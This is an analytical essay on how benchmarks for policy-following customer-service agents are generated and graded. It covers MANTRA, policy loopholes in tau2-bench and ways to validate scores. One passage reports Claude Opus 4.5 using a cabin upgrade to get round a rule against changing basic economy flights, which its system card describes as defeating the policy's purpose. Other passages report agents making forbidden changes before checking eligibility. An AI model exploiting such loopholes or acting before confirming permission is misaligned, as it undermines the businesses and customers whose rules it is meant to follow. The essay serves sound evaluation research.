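1. A language model wrote the formulas directly. They were full of syntax errors and undefined terms.
2. The model received the solver's error messages and corrected its work. The formulas now ran, but they left out many essential rules.
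3. Amazon's automated reasoning tool produced about 600 lines, and an LLM judge estimated that they covered 95% of the policy. Many rules were still too weak. One allowed cancellation within 24 hours of booking, but nothing prohibited it afterwards.
4. The researchers added instructions about such gaps, then reviewed and corrected the formulas by hand.

The cancellation rule illustrates a common problem in translating manuals. When a manual says that customers may cancel within 24 hours, a human reader understands that they may not cancel later unless another rule allows it. Logically, the sentence implies nothing about later cancellations. MANTRA's world models partly avoid this problem, because a precondition forbids the tool call whenever the precondition isn't met. But if the language model omits the precondition, the tool is always allowed. Winston and colleagues conclude that only human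 review can establish whether a translation is complete, and they found some of the weak rules by running agents on the benchmark.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often automatic translation goes wrong. Their system turns policies into rules that block forbidden tool calls. Of the candidate rules that a language model extracted, 36.7% for the airline policy and 13.2% for the retail policy could not work as written. In one case, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the authentication tools. Simple programs found these faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools, without a solver.

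Those programs can't check whether a workable rule is also correct, so Yu and colleagues apply the finished rules to recordings of earlier agents and look for rules that would have blocked many calls in successful attempts. In the domain they used for development, one rule would have refused 95.9% of a tool's calls in successful attempts. A high rate doesn't prove that the rule is wrong, since agents often succeed while breaking the policy, but it helps people choose which rules to review. MANTRA could use recordings in the same way to find checks that are too strict. Unlike a second description by the same language model, recordings provide evidence that doesn't depend on how the model interpreted the manual.

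In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett have one language model translate a legal rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A formal tool then tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. This can expose an unstable translation. But if the first version omits an exception, an accurate English translation will omit it too, and the second logical version will match the first. As with MANTRA, agreement is evidence of a faithful translation only if the model doesn't repeat its mistakes.

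### Which drafts disappear

The searches also affect what the benchmark covers. Anand and colleagues discarded the 406 of 703 drafts that never passed both searches, without reviewing the conflicts. They observed that unresolved conflicts arise mainly when the manual is ambiguous, so the remaining tasks probably over-represent rules that are easy to formalise.

Ambiguous rules might be lost. For example, the airline refund policy says that passengers may be entitled to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours, but it doesn't specify whether this applies to someone who waited and then took the flight. A language model might assume that it does when writing the checks and that it doesn't when writing the world model. Repairs could then alternate between the two readings until the rounds ran out. If the model chose the same reading both times, the task would pass, and the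 benchmark would treat one possible interpretation as the rule. Cao raises a related concern, that translating a policy into formal rules can lose some of its nuance.

Ambiguity doesn't explain every discarded draft. Anand and colleagues think that the automatic loop could have resolved many of them with more time, and the weaker model's poor results show that the language model's ability also matters. People could estimate the bias by counting how many drafts in a random sample of the 406 failed because the manual was unclear.

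Discarding a draft is reasonable if nobody can say what the right answer is, since grading agents on it would be unfair. But discarding such drafts leaves the benchmark with few tasks about unclear rules that employees would have to ask about, and an agent that handles clear rules well may still handle unclear ones badly.

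## When the manual allows more than one right answer

Checks that translate a manual perfectly can still grade agents wrongly if the manual doesn't specify what they should do. Some situations fall outside every rule, and some rules have unclear limits. Whoever writes a check has to pick one answer, so agents that choose another defensible one fail.

The airline policy in tau2-bench is a good example. One clause forbids changes to basic economy flights, but another states that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". Customers with other tickets may change their flights. If a customer with a basic economy ticket wants a different flight, may the agent upgrade the ticket to economy and then change the flight?

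The policy seems to allow each step separately. But "without changing the flights" could be a condition for changing cabin, or could just mean that a cabin change doesn't require a new flight. The policy also doesn't specify whether a ticket bought as basic economy keeps its restrictions after an upgrade. A human employee could ask a supervisor, but the agent has only the policy and its tools.

Two tasks depend on whether an upgrade lifts the restriction on changing flights, and their reference solutions conflict. In Task 32, Ivan Rossi is flying from Newark to Los Angeles via Miami and wants a nonstop flight. The reference solution upgrades the reservation and then changes the flight. In Task 45, a customer with a family emergency asks for a refund, then a different date, then insurance, and the reference solution refuses everything. If an upgrade doesn't lift the restriction, the solution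 to Task 32 breaks the policy, but if it does, agents can fail Task 45 for doing something the policy allows.

Anthropic has described this workaround differently in two documents. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, its announcement of the 2025 model, calls the upgrade an insightful and legitimate solution that the benchmark's designers hadn't anticipated. The model's system card, a longer report on its abilities and risks, describes it as a route to an outcome that the policy was meant to prevent.

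### Auditing the policy clause by clause

Cao calls a point in the manual a policy loophole if a competent agent could justify more than one action there from the written text alone. In an annotation conflict, by contrast, the reference solution breaks the policy under every reading. Correcting the reference solution fixes an annotation conflict, but it doesn't settle what an ambiguous policy means.

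Cao looked for loopholes in tau2-bench's airline and retail policies in two stages. The first stage uses only the policy text. With help from AI tools, Cao applied four tests to each clause:

- Scope: does the clause cover this situation?
- Boundary: does it deal with edge cases?
- Composition: is it clear how it combines with other clauses?
- Assumption: does it depend on something it doesn't state?

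In the second stage, Cao examined tasks that agents had failed. A task counts as affected if the agent relied on a particular clause, the clause is ambiguous or silent on the matter, and a competent human could have defended the same decision. Mistakes by the simulated customer and clear procedural errors by the agent don't count.

The first stage found 17 loopholes, 15 in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. Cao sorts loopholes into five kinds:

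| Kind | Example of an open question | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Scope gap: the policy doesn't cover the situation | May an agent cancel and rebook a flight that it isn't allowed to change? | 4 |
| Silent on edge: a clause covers the topic but not a boundary case | Does the customer have to name a payment method if the price difference is zero? | 6 |
| Conflicting clauses: two clear rules give opposite instructions | | 0 |
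| Implicit precondition: a rule depends on something undefined | From what moment does "within the last 24 hours" count? | 4 |
| Compositional ambiguity: the rules are clear separately but not in sequence | May an agent upgrade a ticket and then change the flight? | 3 |

The only case that looked like a conflict between clauses turned out to be a conflict between annotations. The total also depends on how finely one divides the questions, since two of the 17 are nearly the same question about compensation for delays.

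### How the gaps affected scores

GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks four times, for a total of 1,968 runs. Cao found seven affected airline tasks, involving five of the loopholes, and no affected retail tasks. The table shows how many of the four attempts each model passed.

| Airline task | Open question | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
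| 2 | Compensation without changing the booking | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Offering compensation that nobody has clearly qualified for | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 | Cancelling and rebooking | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 27 | Compensation without changing the booking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 29 | Cancelling and rebooking | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 32 | Upgrading, then changing the flight | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | Upgrading, then changing the flight | 2 | 3 | 1 |
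| Success rate on these tasks | | 32.1% | 42.9% | 35.7% |
| Success rate on the other 43 | | 64.5% | 48.3% | 40.7% |

On average, the models succeeded in 37% of attempts at the affected tasks and 51% of attempts at the others. GPT-5's success rate was 32.4 percentage points lower on the affected tasks, and the other two models' rates were each about 5 points lower. The models were also less consistent on these tasks. The variance across a model's four attempts averaged 0.110, compared with 0.068 on the other tasks. This variance is 0 when all four attempts have the same outcome and 0.25 when two succeed and two fail.

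Cao argues that the affected tasks aren't simply harder, because if they were, the strongest model should lose the least. The argument is reasonable, but these averages are weak evidence. Cao confirmed loopholes only on tasks with at least one failed attempt, so a task that every attempt passed counts as unaffected, whatever its policy clauses say. This lowers the success rate on affected tasks and probably raises their variance. Some failures also had nothing to do with ambiguity. All four of Kimi's attempts at Task 2 ended in tool errors or missing data before it reached the compensation decision, and Mistral failed Task 5 twice after accepting a customer's false claim to be a gold member.

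Tasks 2 and 27 are the most doubtful. Both concern a clause about customers who complain of a delay and want to change or cancel their reservation. The agent may offer them a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation", but the reference solution in both tasks issues one without any change or cancellation. Cao considers it defensible to read "after" as describing the usual order of events rather than a requirement.

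In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) corrected the original tau-bench tasks, including these two. They treat the clause as clear and the certificates as mistakes. Their reading seems better because the clause begins by limiting the offer to customers who want to change or cancel. Cao replies that a trained annotator wouldn't have misread a clear clause, but annotators make mistakes with clear text too.

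If Tasks 2 and 27 are excluded as annotation conflicts, the drop in average success almost disappears. Models passed 30 of 60 attempts (50%) at the other five affected tasks, compared with 51% on unaffected tasks. GPT-5 still scored about 20 points lower on these five tasks than on unaffected ones, but the other two models scored higher. So it isn't clear that loopholes lower scores in general. There is stronger evidence that they make individual verdicts depend on which reading the annotator chose.

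For example, in one attempt at Task 27, GPT-5 read the clause strictly, changed the customer's flights and then issued a certificate for $150, as in the reference solution. The attempt still failed because the new flights didn't match the target database.

Other corrections to the airline tasks helped some models much more than others. When Cuadron and colleagues tested models on the old and corrected tasks, GPT-5 rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, Claude Sonnet 4 from 51.3% to 72.1% and Qwen3-Thinking from 49.3% to 58.5%. GPT-5 moved from last to first of the three. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 70% on the original tasks, but 87.8% and 77.4% on a corrected version. Both sets of corrections also fixed ordinary errors and vague instructions, so the gains don't measure the effect of loopholes alone, but they show that a flawed answer key can hide a large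 difference between models.

### Why no retail task was affected

The retail policy has gaps too. It allows only one call to the tools for exchanging or modifying an order, but doesn't specify whether a failed call counts or whether a customer can return a modified order. Cao attributes these gaps' lack of effect to the tools, which reject any further change once an order has been modified and is no longer "pending". By contrast, airline reservations keep their status after a change, so an agent can upgrade one and then change its flights. The airline policy also warns that the tools don't check whether a customer is eligible for cancellation or compensation.

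According to this explanation, ambiguity affects scores when a policy is too complex for its tools to enforce. The retail tools contain 32 checks on what the agent submits, compared with 18 in the airline tools. But the airline policy also has nearly twice as many conditional clauses, and Cao acknowledges that comparing two domains can't separate the effects of complexity and enforcement.

It may also be that no affected tasks turned up in retail simply because it has only two loopholes. Cao's catalogue lists both as untested, meaning that no current task raises them, and ten of the 15 airline loopholes had no confirmed effect either.

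Researchers could test Cao's claim with a controlled experiment that leaves the airline policy as it is but makes the tools reject flight changes for any reservation originally booked as basic economy. If Cao is right, the upgrade question should stop affecting scores, because the tool's programmer would have settled it even though the policy text would still be ambiguous.

### Revised tasks under an unchanged policy

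Sierra, the company behind Barres and colleagues' tau2-bench, has since released tau3-bench with corrections to the older tasks. Many of the corrections came from outside audits, especially one at Amazon, and some came from Anthropic. Cao compared the two versions and found that 29 of the 50 airline tasks had changed, including all seven affected ones. If the 29 had been chosen at random, the chance of including all seven would have been 1.6%.

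The overlap supports Cao's view that something was wrong with these tasks, but not necessarily that the policy was ambiguous. Sierra put four of them (Tasks 13, 29, 32 and 45) in a category for policy loopholes. It attributed the problems in the other three to incorrect actions or ambiguous instructions.

Sierra rewrote customers' instructions and reference solutions but left both policies unchanged. Rossi now explicitly asks the agent to upgrade the ticket and then change the flight, while the customer in Task 45 refuses an upgrade under any circumstances. Upgrading is therefore correct only in Rossi's task, which Cao presents as a case of opposite answers under the same clause.

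The revised tasks have opposite answers but don't strictly contradict each other. An agent that treats an upgrade as lifting the restriction can pass both, since the customer in Task 45 won't accept one. In effect, Sierra has adopted the permissive reading without writing it into the policy. An agent that reads the clause strictly still fails Task 32, and with a new customer who neither requests nor refuses an upgrade, the right answer would again depend on whether an upgrade lifts the restriction. A benchmark generator keeps creating new customers, so adjusting their instructions one by one isn't a lasting solution.

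### Four ways to deal with an unclear rule

The most direct remedy is to clarify the manual. Cao suggests telling agents not to propose an upgrade as a way around a restriction unless the customer explicitly asks for one. One sentence like this would cover every future task. Anthropic tested a similar remedy and found that Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the workarounds when the policy included a statement that its purpose was to prevent every path to a modification.

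If only the benchmark's copy of the manual is clarified, agents are tested on clearer rules than they will face at work. A company that makes the same change to its real manual avoids this problem and also helps its human staff. But the company has to decide what the rule should be, because a benchmark developer or a language model repairing a draft has no authority to do so.

A benchmark can also keep the unclear text and accept several outcomes. Cuadron and colleagues list several acceptable sequences of calls for some tasks. For Rossi's request, they accept either a separate upgrade followed by the flight change or a direct change to the nonstop flight. Each of Cao's three models once combined the upgrade and the new flight in a single call and failed under the old grading.

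Their list still requires the agent to change the flight. To accept both readings of the policy, the grader would also have to pass a refusal. In the language that Anand and colleagues use for trace-level checks, two conditions would do this:

- `after(change_flight, upgrade_cabin)`
- `before(upgrade_cabin, change_flight)`

An agent passes if it neither upgrades the ticket nor changes the flight, or if it does both in that order. It fails if it changes the flight without first upgrading the ticket, or if it charges the customer for an upgrade and then doesn't change the flight.

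This keeps the manual realistic but makes the grader more lenient. An agent that ignores the customer also passes, unless another check requires it to explain its refusal. People can also overlook acceptable outcomes. For one retail task, Cuadron and colleagues list five sequences in which an agent may process three returns, although there are six. Checking each return separately, regardless of sequence, would avoid that mistake. An agent could also help one customer, refuse another in the same situation, and pass both times. A benchmark could reveal this by running the task repeatedly and reporting how often the agent chose each outcome.

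Letting the agent ask or escalate is closest to how people handle unclear rules. tau2-bench already has a tool for transferring customers to a human. Using it is the reference solution for Task 13, and Kimi did so in all four attempts. But an agent that transferred everyone would do well on such tasks, so the benchmark would also need similar requests with clear answers, where a transfer counts as a failure. The manual also has to be clear about when to escalate. One of the untested airline loopholes is that the manual leaves unclear whether agents should transfer a customer only when the request is impossible, or also when the policy forbids the request.

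A more demanding version of the benchmark could include a simulated supervisor with a fixed ruling on each unclear rule. The grader could then check that the agent asked before changing anything and followed the ruling. The benchmark would stay just as realistic for companies that already expect staff to consult a supervisor.

Ambiguous tasks can also have their own score, as Cao recommends. Princeton HAL, which runs a public leaderboard for agents, instead excludes them from the "clean" version of tau-bench's airline tasks described on its *Benchmark* page. It also excludes tasks with wrong answers or impossible dates, which leaves 26 of the original 50. HAL still reports results on all 50, with a warning that 24 have known problems. The clean set gives a fairer comparison of models, but each task is worth almost four percentage points, and the set doesn't measure how agents handle unclear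 rules. Reporting the ambiguous tasks separately preserves that information if the report gives the agent's choices and not just the share that matched one annotator's reading.

### Finding ambiguous clauses automatically

Cao's audit needs a person to judge each clause. A generator could look for ambiguity by having a language model formalise the same clause several times. If the formal versions differ in meaning, the clause may have more than one reading.

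Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, tested this on 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. A language model translated each requirement into logic five times, and an SMT solver compared every pair of translations. Translations `a` and `b` agree if no situation satisfies either of these formulas:

`C ∧ a ∧ ¬b`

`C ∧ b ∧ ¬a`

`C` stands for background facts, for example that a flow rate can't be negative. If the translations disagree, the solver returns a situation that one translation allows and another forbids. For a requirement to keep a fluid between 33°C and 40°C, it returned the two endpoints, because some translations included them and others didn't. The language model then used this example to rewrite the requirement. The method flagged 12 of the 64 requirements, and all 12 produced consistent translations after rewriting.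 Those translations may still not match what the engineers meant.

Using the method to generate benchmarks from staff manuals is still a proposal. Hall and Eiers gave the model a fixed list of 85 variables, which made the translations easy to compare. Separately written world models of the same manual might use different variables for the same thing. Sets of trace-level checks may be easier to compare because they all refer to the same tools. For the basic economy rule, the solver could look for a trace that one set accepts and another rejects, and return "upgrade the cabin, then change the flight". A person responsible for the manual could answer a question about that trace without reading any logic.

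When MANTRA can't repair a disagreement, it could mark it as a possible ambiguity instead of discarding the draft, although someone would still have to check whether it was a translation error. Using models from different companies might reveal more ambiguities, since GPT-5 and Kimi disagreed about whether Rossi's restriction still applies after an upgrade.

When formal versions of a rule disagree, the generator shouldn't choose one by majority vote. In *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), experts judged 20 formalised security requirements and found that choosing the most common version was unsafe in 25% of cases because it could let violations through. In the paper's method, a solver first orders the versions from strict to loose. For a rule that payment requests must be "authenticated", the strictest versions require a certificate plus further proof, and the loosest accepts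 any valid credentials. A language model then judges how loose the rule can be while still guaranteeing what the text requires, and how strict it can be without going beyond the text.

The method returns a formula for the cases in between, called the ambiguity residue, which describes exactly what a clarifying question needs to settle. It made no unsafe choices in the 20 cases. Among another 152 requirements, inspection of suspicious cases found three unsafe choices, and there may have been more.

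A benchmark could use the same idea to give three verdicts instead of two, although Acar and Goldweber don't propose this. An agent would pass if it complied under every plausible reading and fail if it complied under none. If it complied under only some, whoever is responsible for the manual would review the trace and decide. With a basic economy ticket, an agent that changed the flight without upgrading would fail, while one that upgraded first would need a ruling.

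Recordings of earlier conversations can also help find ambiguous clauses. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system that translates an airline policy into rules and has a language model explain each rule without seeing the original text. The system then applies the rules to recorded conversations and compares the results with the decisions of an LLM judge that has read the policy. A benchmark generator could send clauses where the two often disagree to a person for review.

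## Whether scores on a generated compliance benchmark mean what they seem to

A compliance score can mislead even when the manual is clear, because an agent can fail a generated task without breaking a rule, or pass one without following any. A company that reads "50% compliance" needs to know how often each happens. MANTRA is a useful case because Anand and colleagues published a breakdown of agents' failures and some of the checks.

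### How six small models did

Anand and colleagues ran six models on all 285 tasks, five times each. Four are open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters (Qwen3, Gemma4, GPT-OSS and Qwen3.6), and two are small commercial models (GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5). An attempt passes only if it satisfies every check.

Qwen3.6, the largest of the open models, did best overall, but none of the six complied at a very high rate. For the two smallest models, the published domain scores combine to give these totals:

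| Model | Success rate on one attempt | Tasks passed at least once in five attempts | Tasks passed all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 | 48% | 175 of 285 | 99 of 285 |
| Qwen3 | 42% | 158 of 285 | 75 of 285 |

The scores for individual domains are harder to use because their labels seem to be mixed up. The pass rates listed under "Cabin" are multiples of 1/63, which fits the 63 operations tasks but not the 43 cabin safety tasks. Anand and colleagues call retail the hardest domain, but its reported scores fit the number of airline tasks.

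There appear to be no published results for stronger models. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might comply more often, so these figures are weak evidence about today's best agents.

Agents failed 10,895 checks across all runs. The benchmark has about 1,300 checks, each applied to 30 attempts, so agents failed roughly 28% of the time.

| Type of failure | Failed checks | Share |
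|---|---|---|
| Missing required call | 6,349 | 58% |
| Forbidden call | 2,184 | 20% |
| Missing anchor call | 2,006 | 18% |
| Wrong order | 250 | 2% |
| No accepted alternative satisfied | 105 | 1% |

An anchor is the call that an ordering check uses as its reference point. In `after(assign_warehouse_picker, check_inventory)`, the anchor is `check_inventory`, so the anchor is missing if an agent assigns a picker without ever checking the stock.

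Agents rarely made the right calls in the wrong order. But the table counts failed checks, and one mistake can fail several. In Maya Torres's task, an agent that skips the stock check fails both the check that requires that call and the check that it comes before the picker. The table may therefore overstate how often agents skip required calls compared with how often they make forbidden ones.

### Writing before reading

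Nearly all the calls that agents most often omitted were lookups. Agents failed 615 checks for `get_item_details` and 357 for `get_order_details` in retail, and 449 for `check_inventory` in operations. The forbidden call they made most often in operations was `create_purchase_order`, with 178 failures. Anand and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend to make changes before checking whether they are allowed to.

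They illustrate this with a retail customer who wants to swap one item for another on an order that can no longer be changed. Qwen3.6 passed all five times. It looked up the customer's ID and profile, the order, both items and the product, and changed nothing. Qwen3 and Gemma4 failed all five times by making the same two calls:

1. `get_order_details`
2. `modify_pending_order_items`

The second call is a real error, because the order's status meant the agent should have stopped. The tool would probably have rejected the change, in which case final-state grading would miss the error. Both models did begin with a lookup, but they either read too little or ignored what they had read.

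Anand and colleagues also calculate a premature-write rate, the share of attempts in which an agent calls a tool that changes something before any tool that looks something up. Qwen3.6 had a rate of zero in the airline and retail domains, where it outperformed the other models. The researchers suggest that training or prompting could teach smaller models to look things up first. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma4 also had a rate of zero in one of these two domains and still did worse than Qwen3.6 there. The number of lookups seems to matter more. In the retail domain, Qwen3.6 averaged 4.1 lookups per successful attempt, compared with 1.8 to 2.6 for the other models.

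### When a failed check is not a broken rule

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about what a benchmark is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

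MANTRA does better than most benchmarks, since Anand and colleagues report confidence intervals and analyse the failures. Bean and colleagues recommend analysing failures to find out whether models fail because they lack the ability being tested or for some other reason. Models may fail MANTRA's tasks for several other reasons.

Scores also depend partly on how agents fill in arguments. A "missing required call" means that the agent never called the tool with the arguments in the check, but it may have called it with different ones. An agent that entered the price of Priya Nand's laptop with sales tax included would fail the delivery check even if it had arranged the right delivery. Anand and colleagues don't separate such cases from skipped steps. They also attribute the low scores in the tau2-bench domains to the tools' more complex arguments, and handling those is more a matter of skill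 with tools than of obedience to a manual.

Bean and colleagues suggest testing such side skills separately. For MANTRA, one could remove the manual, tell the agent in plain words which action to take, and measure how often it fills in the call correctly.

Some checks may require lookups that the manual doesn't. In the exchange task, Qwen3 and Gemma4 also failed the checks for looking up the two items. But the items don't matter if the order can't be changed, so an agent that looked up only the order and explained the problem to the customer would have failed without doing anything wrong. `get_item_details` is the most frequently missing call that Anand and colleagues list, so it would help to know how many of its 615 failures are like this.

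A check can also be wrong. In one printed task, the agent is asked to give a patient, Lena Cross, eye drops for an irritation. On inspection, she has a faint glow, which is a sign of radiation poisoning according to the *Sneaky Sasquatch* guide. The guide's treatment is anti-radiation medication, but the printed checks require `give_medicine` with the argument `bed_rest`. An agent that followed the guide would fail, and the analysis would count the failure as a missing required call. Unless the checks are misprinted, both the solver and the human inspection missed this error.

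Two other medical tasks treat similar requests differently. One asks only for a diagnosis. The guide says to give the patient suitable food after the tests, but the agent is expected not to, because nobody asked for treatment. The other asks the agent to "evaluate" a patient for a possible cold injury, and requires it to order bed rest. An agent that always stops after the diagnosis, or always goes on to treatment, will therefore fail one of the two tasks, even though both readings of the request are defensible, like the two readings of a policy loophole.

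Some attempts failed for reasons other than misapplying the manual's rules. GPT-OSS crashed in 7.6% of its attempts overall and in 23.4% in one domain. In another domain, 21% of Claude Haiku 4.5's failures were replies without any tool call. Anand and colleagues suspect that a very long manual made the model passive. The model may instead have asked a question, possibly with nobody to answer it, since they don't describe a simulated customer.

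Finally, all-or-nothing scoring turns small faults into low scores. If an agent satisfies each independent check 95% of the time, it passes about 74% of its attempts when there are six checks (0.95⁶) and 86% when there are three. The average number of checks in MANTRA's domains ranges from 2.8 to 6.2, so an agent that is equally careful in every domain can still get quite different scores.

Real failures are not independent, as the exchange task shows. If an agent fails each of six checks 5% of the time, its score can be anywhere from 70%, if its failures never coincide, to 95%, if they always do. All-or-nothing scoring makes sense for a company that can't tolerate a single skipped identity check, but a score of 74% doesn't mean that the agent ignores a quarter of the manual.

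### When a passed task is not evidence of compliance

Other faults raise scores. In one published airline task, the agent has to say which payment methods a customer has saved, and in another it has to give a customer's reservation numbers. The only check in each task is whether the agent looks up the customer. It doesn't cover the answer, so an agent could name the wrong credit card and still pass. Neither task puts much pressure on the agent to break a rule.

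Two published retail tasks ask for changes to an order, and the checks require the agent to look up the order and leave it unchanged. An agent that looked everything up and never changed anything would pass both, as well as the two airline tasks and the exchange task. Anand and colleagues may not have chosen these five tasks to be typical, but the tasks suggest another explanation for Qwen3.6's lead in the two domains, which is that it reads a lot and rarely acts. That can be a good habit, but it doesn't show that the model knows when the policy allows a change.

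Baselines would help interpret these scores. An agent that did nothing revealed a weakness in tau-bench that comparing real models would not have revealed. The equivalent for MANTRA is a read-only agent that makes every relevant lookup. If it passed 35% of the retail tasks, a model's score of 40% would be unimpressive.

Zhu and colleagues also recommend examining outliers. If agents consistently fail an easy task, the task may be impossible, and if they succeed only on difficult tasks, those tasks may contain a shortcut. The 110 tasks that Gemma4 never passed would be a good place to start, especially if other models never passed them either.

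Even with perfect checks, a company couldn't use the score to predict how often its agent will break rules. MANTRA spreads its tasks over the manual to test rarely used passages too, while real customers may mostly raise the same few issues. Bean and colleagues recommend sampling tasks to represent the whole range of work. A company could approximate this by weighting each task according to how often it receives similar requests.

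### Whether a benchmark favours the model that wrote it

GPT-5.4 wrote MANTRA's tasks and checks, and one of the tested models, GPT-5.4-mini, belongs to the same family. Studies of simpler benchmarks show that models can have an advantage on tests they wrote.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had three models write texts in four languages that the models know poorly, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated each text into English, and the model that wrote the text graded the translations. The researchers compared each model's rank on its own benchmark with its rank on the other two, where 1 is the best. A negative bias means that a model ranks better on its own benchmark. In a second version, an unrelated program graded the translations.

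| Model | Average rank on its own benchmark | Average rank on the others | Bias | Bias with an independent grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.48 | −0.26 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.22 | 1.52 | −0.29 | −0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.12 | 1.67 | −0.55 | −0.09 |

Every model came first on its own benchmark. The independent grader reduced this bias but didn't eliminate it, because each model tends to write in repetitive patterns that it can translate better than other models can.

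Two of the results are reassuring for MANTRA. The bias was much smaller when the models wrote the texts in English, the language of all MANTRA's manuals. The three models also ranked weaker open models consistently, with one exception, and the bias mattered most when strong models judged each other.

*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models favor themselves mainly through wrong answer keys, a different cause that is more relevant to compliance checks. Seven models wrote questions and answer keys for mathematics and language understanding. Compared with their results on human-made benchmarks, the models had an advantage on their own questions equal to about 10% of the average model's accuracy in mathematics and 6% in language understanding. Wrong answer keys accounted for 67% and 80% of this bias, respectively. A model that makes the same mistake when writing the key and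 when taking the test gets credit for the wrong answer.

MANTRA doesn't use a model for grading, so no judge can favour models from its own family. But if GPT-5.4 misreads a rule and the check is wrong as a result, GPT-5.4-mini may misread the rule the same way and pass, while a model that understands it fails. Qwen3.6 did better overall than GPT-5.4-mini, so the results show no obvious favouritism, but they don't rule out a smaller advantage. Someone could test this by having another company's model generate tasks from the same manuals and comparing the rankings, as Xu and colleagues did.

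Using several generators also reduces the bias. Yuan and colleagues had models reword one another's questions and correct their answer keys using the other models' answers. They then combined the resulting benchmarks, giving more weight to those that agreed with the rest. The average correlation with human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. MANTRA could use one company's model to write the checks and another's to write the world model, which might also make the solver's comparison more informative.

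A generator that learns from test results could cause a further problem by tailoring its tasks to the models it has seen. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), in which an AI agent proposes benchmarks and gets feedback on how models perform, also tests extra models whose results the agent never sees. MANTRA doesn't use such feedback, but generators need this kind of control if they adjust the difficulty of their tasks to particular models, as Keren and colleagues did with AppWorld.

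### Whether generated and hand-made benchmarks agree

A benchmark could still rank models correctly even if its individual verdicts are unreliable. For conversational agents, the most direct evidence is the high correlation Levi and Kadar found between scores on IntellAgent's generated tasks and scores on tau-bench.

A high correlation between scores doesn't guarantee that the rankings agree. Suppose four models score 20, 40, 80 and 82 on one benchmark and 22, 38, 84 and 80 on another. The correlation is above 0.99, but the two best models have swapped places, and a company is most likely to be choosing between those two. Levi and Kadar also found that the ranking changes from one category of policy to another. A company that cares mainly about one category, such as customers' consent, could pick the wrong model by relying on the overall score.

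*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) distinguishes convergent validity, where measures of the same ability agree, from discriminant validity, where they can be told apart from measures of other abilities. A compliance benchmark should therefore agree closely with other tests of conduct, such as SOPBench, and less closely with tests that mostly check the final state, such as tau2-bench. If MANTRA ranked models exactly as tau2-bench does, its trace-level checks would add nothing to the ranking, though they might still help developers find faults. The two benchmarks share three domains, so their rankings would be fairly easy to compare, but Anand and colleagues don't report a comparison.

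Correlations also require running many models. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) proposes quality measures for conversational benchmarks that need neither a large set of agents nor a hand-made benchmark for comparison. These measures can't show that a score predicts anything, but they can identify inconsistent tasks, and policies that the tasks don't cover well enough, before anyone pays for a large test.

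### How to validate the scores

Five kinds of evidence would make a compliance score easier to trust. Some exist already, at least in part, and others are proposals.

| Evidence | What it would reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | Checks that misread the manual | Partly tried: Anand and colleagues inspected all validated tasks but report no independent grading |
| Running a compliant trace | Impossible tasks and checks that are too strict | Standard for coding tasks, only proposed for MANTRA |
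| Seeded violations | How many real breaches the checks miss | Proposal, with a related method in use for coding tasks |
| A changed rule | Whether checks and agents really depend on the manual | Proposal |
| Comparison with deployment records | Whether higher scores mean fewer breaches at work | Tried for coding agents with user ratings, a proposal for compliance |

**Agreement with experts.** People who know the manual should grade a sample of traces without seeing the checks. A reviewer who reads a plausible check first may accept it too easily, which could explain how the inspectors missed the bed rest. At least two experts should grade each trace independently. If they agree with each other on only 85% of traces, a grader that agrees with one of them on 84% is doing about as well as possible. Experts often disagree. In Bean and colleagues' review, pairs of reviewers assessed the same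 papers with a detailed codebook, and their agreement averaged only 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The checklist by Zhu and colleagues recommends an automatic solver that completes each task, to show that the task is set up correctly. The test run that Anand and colleagues propose for MANTRA might not catch the error in Cross's treatment, because a trace derived from the faulty checks would also prescribe bed rest. A trace that an expert wrote from the manual alone would fail the checks and expose the error.

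To seed violations, an expert takes a compliant trace and deliberately breaks one rule, for example by deleting the stock check or adding a forbidden purchase order. The developers then count how many of these traces pass. The expert has to choose the violations from the manual, because the benchmark's checks would nearly always catch violations derived from the checks themselves. SWE-Bench++ checks its parsers similarly, using tests altered to fail.

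Deliberately producing false successes can also expose flaws in a benchmark's grader. In CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, the grader counted one kind of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the command had never run. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw raised the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

With enough compliant and seeded traces, developers can estimate two error rates. The false-alarm rate `f` is the share of compliant attempts that fail, and the miss rate `m` is the share of non-compliant attempts that pass. If an agent's true compliance is `c`, its expected score is:

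`score = c × (1 − f) + (1 − c) × m`

Suppose `f` is 6% and `m` is 15%, which are invented but plausible rates:

| True compliance | Compliant attempts that pass | Non-compliant attempts that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75.2% | 3.0% | 78.2% |
| 95% | 89.3% | 0.8% | 90.1% |

The first agent's score is nearly right because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. The second agent's score is about five points too low, so a real 15-point difference between them shows up as about 12 points. A perfect agent would score 94%.

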